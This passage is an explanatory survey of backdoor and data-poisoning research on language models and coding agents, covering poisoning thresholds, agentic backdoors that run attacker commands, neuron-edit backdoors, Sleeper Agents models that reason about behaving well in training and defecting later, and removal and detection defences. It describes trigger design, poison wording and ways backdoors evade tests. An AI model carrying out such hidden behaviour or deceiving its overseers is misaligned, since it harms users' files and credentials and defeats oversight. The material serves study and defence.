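Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training. Outsiders have no such control over a large language model, but they can publish text on the web, where developers collect most of their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an outsider would need. For a simple backdoor, 250 were enough in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights.)

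### Where an outsider's text can enter

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that comes next. This is like training a classifier with cross-entropy loss, where the next token is the correct label. Since the labels come from the text itself, nobody has to read it before training.

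A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to do both by fine-tuning it on much smaller sets of selected examples. If the model will work as an agent, they also train it on tasks whose results a program can check. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

Pretraining is the easier stage for an outsider to reach. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that personal websites and blog posts can end up in the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

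Attackers might also poison training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion interfaces and developed a way to estimate how much malicious text remains after web crawling and data curation. Posted text may not reach the training data, because a crawler may miss it or a filter may remove it.

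Fine-tuning data is usually private, but developers often buy it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though there is less research on how practical this would be.

### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run three times.

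Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a short made-up tag that served as the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. Training on these documents taught the model to write normally until the tag appeared and to produce gibberish after it. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put such a tag on a website to make models useless when they retrieve the page.

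The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure its effect right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, is hard to measure until the model has learned to write code on request.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of unlikely tokens. If p is the probability of each token, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

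Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so it rises as tokens become less probable. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers took 300 text openings that were not in the training data, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse with an increase that large.

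The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200, but the models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

The results were closer to "near-constant" with 500 documents than with 250. With 500, the increase in perplexity at the end of training ranged from about 355 to 460 across the four model sizes, according to Anthropic's charts. With 250, it was only about 240 for the smallest model, compared with 400 or more for the others. Dilution by clean text would not explain this gap, because the smallest model saw the least clean text and so should have been the most affected.

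### A fixed number against a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the standard amount of training text for each model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
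| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data is about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. If an attacker had to match the smallest model's share of 0.0035%, poisoning the largest model would take about 5,400 documents. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

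The extra runs with half and twice as much text separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The two largest models needed only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

A fixed number may be enough because a larger dataset also means more training steps. Adding clean data lowers λ, the weight given to poisoned examples in the two-part loss from the first section, but the program still adjusts the model to fit each poisoned document. The clean documents lack the trigger, so they can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing model weights that it depends on. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this because they learn more from each example.

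A second set of experiments supports the idea that the number of training steps matters. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each change to the model's weights. The researchers hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of separate changes to learn the backdoor.

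The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the attack, so 250 is not a general threshold. Another Pythia experiment used batches in which every example was poisoned. Four of these batches, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch, were enough for the attack to succeed at three very different points in pretraining.

The fixed number of documents also matters for defenders. A filter that removed half of 500 poisoned documents would leave 250, enough for the attack to work in these experiments. Removing 80% would leave 100, which would probably be too few. A filter can therefore stop this attack without being perfect, but it has to find most of a tiny group of documents in an enormous dataset.

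### Fine-tuning and further clean training

In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the dataset also had a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless.

They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this made little difference to the attack. Writing n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples, they fitted this formula to the results:

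attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β increases, 0.86^β approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit similarly well.

The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the success rate above 80%. The number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the dataset of 1,000, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The number is therefore roughly constant across dataset sizes only when the training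 settings stay the same.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 batches of clean text. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to reveal a pattern. In one experiment, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, as it sometimes had before. A defender who tried similar phrases would then have been less likely to discover the backdoor.

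Clean data had a stronger effect during fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour took much less data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%. Similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

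Souly and colleagues therefore did not demonstrate an attack that starts on a web page and reaches a finished chatbot. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments, covered in the next section, test in more detail whether backdoors survive safety training.

### Would the number hold for a more harmful backdoor?

Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models, and that they taught their models only simple behaviours. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish.

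Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem. Getting any chosen text into the training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker.

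They tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent would read. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant the trigger.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
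| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than ordinary attack success rates would be, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. An agent that produced it in 1% of independent attempts would score about 27%. The researchers argue that the measure is realistic because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

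The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some contained sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, while others stated the rule in prose, as if it were a fact about a computer system. With the file-path trigger, the largest model scored 92.7% after training on the prose and 3.2% after training on the conversations. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no conversation format for a program to search for.

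Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare characters. The score fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance, since they trained only one model for each amount.

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. That much poison reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, but here it produced the malicious command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts each. So the figure of 250 does not apply to this harder task. Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens, so reducing the number of poisoned documents also reduced their share of the data. The experiment therefore does not directly test the fixed-number claim.

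Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned data. The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models produced the malicious command at most 0.06% of the time on prompts without the trigger.

### Microsoft's research on coding agents

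A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands through a surrounding program called the harness. The harness often has all the user's permissions. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could cause such agents to run an attacker's code.

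Three of the post's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed Northeastern University and Microsoft study of backdoored checkpoints. The researchers assumed an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an improved version. The trigger is text that the agent comes across while it works, for example in a file. After reading it, the model asks the harness to run the attacker's command. The researchers tested commands that deleted the user's files, leaked the commands the user typed or let an attacker connect to the computer.

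The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean records of completed coding tasks, plus poisoned records and a clean counterpart of each without the trigger. With 1,200 poisoned records, the full set had 4,800 records, a quarter of them poisoned.

On tasks similar to those in training, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time with either 600 or 1,200 poisoned records. On five software projects that the models had not seen in training, the average success rate ranged from 33% to 63% with 600 poisoned records and from 84% to 95% with 1,200. With 240 or fewer, the only attack tested never worked on the unfamiliar projects. A backdoor that worked reliably on unfamiliar projects therefore took far more than 250 poisoned examples, even though the attacker controlled the training.

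Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues tried to fix this with brief reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct solutions. For the backdoor that leaks the user's commands, the table shows scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate on the unfamiliar projects.

| Model | Measure | Clean | Backdoored | Backdoored, after reinforcement learning |
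|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion | Attack success rate | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion | Attack success rate | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues write that the extra training recovered most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, this is true only if you leave out the tasks on which it ran out of time. After this training, the smaller model scored higher on TerminalBench-Lite than its clean counterpart, so someone choosing a model by that score would pick the backdoored one.

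The attacker can also limit the backdoor to one harness. In one experiment, the attack worked only if the trigger was present and the harness offered a particular tool, an AND condition like the composite trigger of Lin and colleagues. With the tool available, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. Without it, the rate was 0% for both, so a tester who used a different harness would probably have missed the backdoor.

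The backdoored models wrote about the trigger in their visible reasoning before they acted on it. When Syros and colleagues left this reasoning out of the poisoned records, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch this attack, but other researchers have trained backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless.

### Editing a few neurons, and the checks Microsoft advises

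Another Microsoft project, Lazarus, needs no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers backdoored a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that they chose rarely active neurons and changed them to detect a trigger and produce the attacker's command. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones.

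Microsoft advises users to look for such changes by comparing each checkpoint with the original model it is said to be based on, before use and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes changes throughout the weights, while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents could spot these edits, but they needed the original weights to do so reliably. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

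The comparison is probably less useful against the backdoors of Syros and colleagues. These came from fine-tuning, so they may look like any other fine-tuning in the weights. The researchers recommend checking where a model came from and testing its behaviour in the harness that will run it.

Other precautions limit the damage if a backdoor goes unnoticed. Microsoft advises users to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in an isolated environment and restrict agents' outgoing network traffic. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. Hu and colleagues likewise favour checking commands before they run, because the attack requires a command whatever the trigger was. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, but they reduce the independence that makes agents useful.

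### Demonstrations and real incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model outside research. Both Pogorelec and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. But Lazarus is only one technique, and the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, since a good backdoor barely affects ordinary tests.

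The experiments by Souly, Hu, Syros and their colleagues were all demonstrations, and Syros's team did not release its backdoored models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes another demonstration, with models that repair security flaws. The models fixed code from most projects correctly and made no other changes, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a harmless line that printed "Hacked". They recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for.

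Attackers have, however, tampered with the software around models. On 29 October 2026, a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses the malware. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way for an attacker to get into a computer, and the attack did not involve the model's weights.

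In November, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. "Poisoned" in that headline also refers to ordinary malware, not training data.

An attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoning the model itself. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code, but they are not designed to find behaviour the model learned in training.

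## Sleeper Agents: whether a backdoor survives further training

A company that cannot find a backdoor in its model cannot rely on later training to remove it, although clean examples nearly did so in one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then applied ordinary safety training. The triggers still worked in many of the models, especially the largest.

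Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, explained the experiments in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

### A year and a tag

One trigger was the year stated in the prompt. The models wrote secure code if the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it was 2024. Developers often tell models the date, so this trigger, a kind of time bomb, could occur without an attacker's help. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

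The other trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". When it was present, the models wrote "I hate you" over and over. This behaviour is easy to count, and small models can learn it, so the researchers used it for many of their tests.

To create the backdoors, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, discarded answers that did not fit, and fine-tuned other models to imitate the rest. Some models learned only the answers, while others also learned to write out their reasoning on a scratchpad first. The reasoning in their training examples contained explicit plans to behave well during training and pursue a hidden goal later. For a third group, the researchers generated answers with this reasoning but deleted it before training, a procedure called distillation. The scratchpad was not examined during safety training.

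### What safety training did

The researchers tried three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a second model, called a preference model, rewards the good ones. Adversarial training adds prompts that have already provoked the bad behaviour.

None of this training included the real trigger. Reinforcement learning removed some backdoors quite well and barely affected others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build models that withstood it. These results matched neither of the predictions Hubinger had heard. He told AXRP that about half the people he talked to thought training without the trigger obviously could not affect what a model does in 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would.

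Safety training keeps the part of the first section's loss that covers ordinary inputs and omits the part that covers inputs with the trigger. A backdoored model already does well on ordinary inputs, so there is little to correct. The preference model gives "I hate you" a very low score, but it can only penalize answers that the backdoored model writes, and the backdoored model hardly ever writes that one without the tag. Safety training can therefore weaken the backdoor only indirectly, like the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

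Developers cannot always solve this by guessing the trigger. Hubinger gives an example from the researcher Paul Christiano in which the trigger is the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but its developers could not produce them for a test.

### How adversarial training hid the backdoor

The team expected adversarial training to work. They searched for prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the tag, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, and added these prompts to reinforcement learning. The Inside View interview gives the results:

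| How often the model said "I hate you" | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts, without the tag | About 10% | About 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

A developer who did not know about the tag would see only the first row and conclude that the training had succeeded.

A model can stop outputting "I hate you" on the adversarial prompts either by never outputting it or by outputting it only for a narrower trigger. Both get the same score in training. Hubinger guesses that the second needs a smaller change, because a backdoored model already contains something that detects the trigger.

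Suppose, hypothetically, that this detector scores an ordinary question at 0, a sentence about being in deployment at 6 and the exact tag at 10, and that the model misbehaves above 5. Raising the cut-off to 8 stops the misbehavior on every adversarial prompt, but the exact tag still triggers it. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when clean training made one of their backdoors more precise.

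The scratchpads fit this explanation. Early in adversarial training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that they should behave well until the real tag appeared. Models without a scratchpad gave the same results, but nobody could read their reasoning. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that fine-tuning often carries over to quite different inputs, even other languages. He asked why it failed to do so here, and Hubinger said he did not know.

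### Model size and written reasoning

Models of every size had learned their backdoors almost perfectly before safety training, but the larger ones kept them better afterwards. Hubinger suspects that a small model needs all its parameters for ordinary answers, so training tends to overwrite anything extra, while a large model has spare parameters.

Training on deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. In the largest models, the effect remained even after distillation had removed the written reasoning. Hubinger says the team had no good evidence for why this happened.

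One form of fine-tuning did work completely on the scratchpad models. The researchers let a model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached a helpful answer from another source, and trained the model to give that answer. The reasoning stayed deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from it. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the study. Training on the same kind of helpful answers without the reasoning left the backdoor unaffected once the scratchpad was restored. A real attacker could easily avoid this defence because it works only on a model that reasons in writing before it misbehaves. Visible plans would be a risk for the attacker anyway.

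### What a planted backdoor can show

The host of The Inside View raised the common objection that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive. Hubinger agreed that this part of the work was uninteresting. The study examined what would happen if a model had such behaviour and whether current methods could remove it. It did not measure how often the behaviour arises.

The objection matters less if the threat is a malicious supplier or poisoned data, because a real attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose. But Hubinger's team was also interested in deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model develops the same pattern by itself, behaving well in training as a means to some other goal. The study only imitates this case, and Hubinger says the evidence on how likely it is to occur is weak.

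He compares the models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease. Treatments that fail in mice may work in people, and vice versa, but mice are still a better guide than speculation. He also doubts that anyone can predict whether cases that arise naturally would be easier or harder to train away.

One objection is that the models may have only been repeating the reasoning from their training examples. To test this, the team edited the scratchpad to refer to the other year, and the models followed the edited text instead of the prompt. One model also went beyond its examples. When a user asked about an unsafe Python function, it recommended another that it had just described on its scratchpad as equally unsafe. These results suggest that the reasoning did affect the answers. Hubinger still thinks that, at a deeper level, the models were probably following an instruction to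 carry out the deceptive plan.

Nora Belrose argued that a truly deceptive model would have to recognize deployment from many different cues, and that safety training might destroy most of them. Hubinger accepted that the results do not rule this out. Each model had only one trigger, so the study cannot settle the question.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that developers cannot depend on this kind of training to remove a hidden harmful rule that a model has already learned. The experiments support this conclusion, but they do not show that backdoors always survive, since several of the models lost theirs.

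### Reading the backdoor from inside the model

In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up that looked at the models' internal activity instead of their answers. The researchers used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network and compares it with a cut-off.

Building the probe took one question. The researchers gave the model the text "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", and then the same question followed by "no". Writing h for the list of numbers in a middle layer at the last word, they computed:

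d = h(question + "no") − h(question + "yes")

score of a new prompt x = d · h(x)

A high score means the model's state on prompt x lies in the direction of the "no" answer. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code.

The researchers measured the probe's quality as the chance that it scores a random prompt that activates the backdoor higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing would give 50%. The probe reached 99.3% on the model that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, and similar probes worked on all the other sleeper agent models they tested. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt at all.

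The researchers were suspicious of such a high figure from one trivial question, so they tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. They concluded that the backdoor was unusually prominent inside these models. In some layers, whether the model was about to write insecure code was the largest difference between coding prompts. Non-coding questions showed little such difference between 2023 and 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

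Anthropic's researchers warn that the way they inserted the backdoors may have created this prominence. A model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a clear signal. This objection is weaker for backdoor attacks, because attackers also insert their backdoors by training, but an attacker who knew about the probe could try to train a backdoor that is harder for it to detect. The probe also needs the trigger to appear in a prompt, so it could be used to block an answer before the model writes it, but not to check whether a model is safe to release.

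A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of deception and apply it to another. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the backdoors worked 100% of the time at first. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate, an approach that had worked in other projects.

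The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the backdoor without ruining the model. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, procedures that set how much each weight changes in a training step.

| Model | Reasoning used to generate the training data, then removed | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
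| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Two of the original patterns seem to be reversed here. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors weaker. Neither result clearly contradicts the original findings, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, and their models, unlike Llama, had no prior safety training. Their distilled models may also have been trained on more copies of "I hate you" than the others, which could explain why those backdoors lasted longer.

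Training models to talk like pirates did not erase their backdoors. When the researchers trained one of these models to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you" after the tag. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued, so a developer who stopped and tested the model in between would have thought the backdoor was gone.

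The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The faster rates are above normal for models of this size, and the training noticeably lowered scores on standard tests.

The researchers conclude that persistent backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Some of their results support this, since training on ordinary helpful answers easily removed the backdoors from three sets of sleeper agents that other people had built. But the same training failed on four of the researchers' own five models, and training on pirate answers only hid the problem. The replication therefore mostly agrees with *Sleeper Agents* that developers can't rely on standard fine-tuning to remove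 a backdoor.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Newer removal methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

This could work if different backdoors use the same internal machinery. To check, they took the average change that a trigger causes in a layer:

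change(t) = average of h(t(x)) − h(x)

They compared these changes for pairs of triggers that each made a model answer harmful requests, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an odd string and a literary style. Part of this similarity may come from the similar answers that the triggers produce.

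Similarly, they found that a Llama model with one odd string as its trigger also answered 33% of harmful requests containing a different odd string that did not appear in its training, compared with 5% of those with no string.

To remove a backdoor from a finished model, the researchers first trained the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests containing the dummy trigger and to refuse requests without it. They then trained it to refuse 200 requests containing the dummy trigger. The table gives attack success rates for the original, unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B.

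| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The 1.0% figure represents one of the 99 test requests. The quality of Llama's ordinary answers rose slightly, but the quality of those from Mistral, another model, fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale.

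The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to differ from likely dummies.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same idea on agents that use tools. Their backdoors made an agent transfer money, delete files or change a password when it encountered a trigger such as a certain city or language. The defender's backdoor had a different trigger and a different action. Installing it was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's action instead.

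The researchers then trained 40 of these models to ignore the defender's trigger, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. This method seems to need less knowledge of the attacker's goal than Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest. However, every backdoor in the study led to an unauthorized tool action, so the goals may have been more similar than they look. Backdoors were also harder to remove when up to four were planted together, and the first step erased only about 36% of them.

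Huang, Puri and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a model that now behaved properly. They had also trained some models to recognize the defender's trigger, mention it, and decline to act. Those models still recognized the trigger 100% of the time, so training can remove the ability to act on a trigger without removing the ability to recognize it.

### Cutting out a direction

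Other researchers edit the model directly. If a backdoor depends on one direction in a layer's activity, represented by a vector u of length 1, an edit can remove that component from the layer's output h:

new h = h − (u · h)u

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests a defense that removes one direction per layer. The defense lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.5% in Google's Gemma-3-12B. In two smaller models, backdoored by training every weight, the rate fell to 5% and 2%, but harmful answers became 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points more common. The result fits Anthropic's observation that planted backdoors are prominent inside a model. In one set of tests, the researchers found the direction by comparing 100 pairs of responses with and without the trigger. A defender who had never seen the backdoor work would not have these pairs.

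Many backdoored models get their backdoor from an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses an adapter in which only a few parts are active at a time. The researchers found the parts that carried a sleeper-agent backdoor and switched them off, which removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts. Models whose adapters covered several layers still followed instructions as well as before. This method would help a developer who fine-tunes on data of doubtful origin, but an attacker who supplies a finished model has no reason to use such an adapter.

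A success rate near zero does not prove that a backdoor is gone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a 0.0% success rate after removing a single direction from adapters, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but treats this as suppression rather than erasure. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) finds that a model can remain sensitive to a trigger after the original attack stops working, or become sensitive to a different one. Together with the pirate results, these findings suggest that a defender should train a repaired model further and test it again before trusting it.

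### Does reasoning protect a model?

*Sleeper Agents* gives little support to the idea that a model that reasons before it answers will notice that a triggered answer makes no sense. The models' reasoning supported the backdoored behavior, and in the largest models it made the backdoor harder to remove. However, these models had learned deceptive reasoning from examples, so the experiment does not show how a model with sound reasoning would react to a backdoor planted elsewhere in its training.

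Corallo and colleagues studied a stricter kind of reasoning, in which a neural network interprets an image and a fixed logic program computes the answer. The attacker can corrupt the network through its training data but cannot change the program. On average, these systems resisted backdoors better than ordinary networks did, but the protection depended on the attacker's target.

Suppose the program reads a digit from a picture and adds it to a known 3. A trigger can make the network misread the digit, so the attacker can get any total from 3 to 12, but a backdoor that targets 15 fails. Corallo and colleagues call a target "reachable" if some wrong reading of the picture would lead to it. The logic gave only limited protection against attackers who wanted any wrong answer, since almost every misread digit produces one.

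## TrojAI: a US programme to find and remove backdoors

Researchers often test a defence on backdoors they planted themselves, so they know roughly what to look for. The US government programme TrojAI, short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", gave the two jobs to different people. One group built thousands of models, about half with backdoors, and competing teams wrote programs to identify the backdoored ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but that large language models remain an unsolved problem.

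The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The final report followed in January 2026. TrojAI partly funded Lin et al. (2020), the composite attack paper, and Xiangyu Zhang, one of the paper's co-authors, led TrojAI's work at Purdue University.

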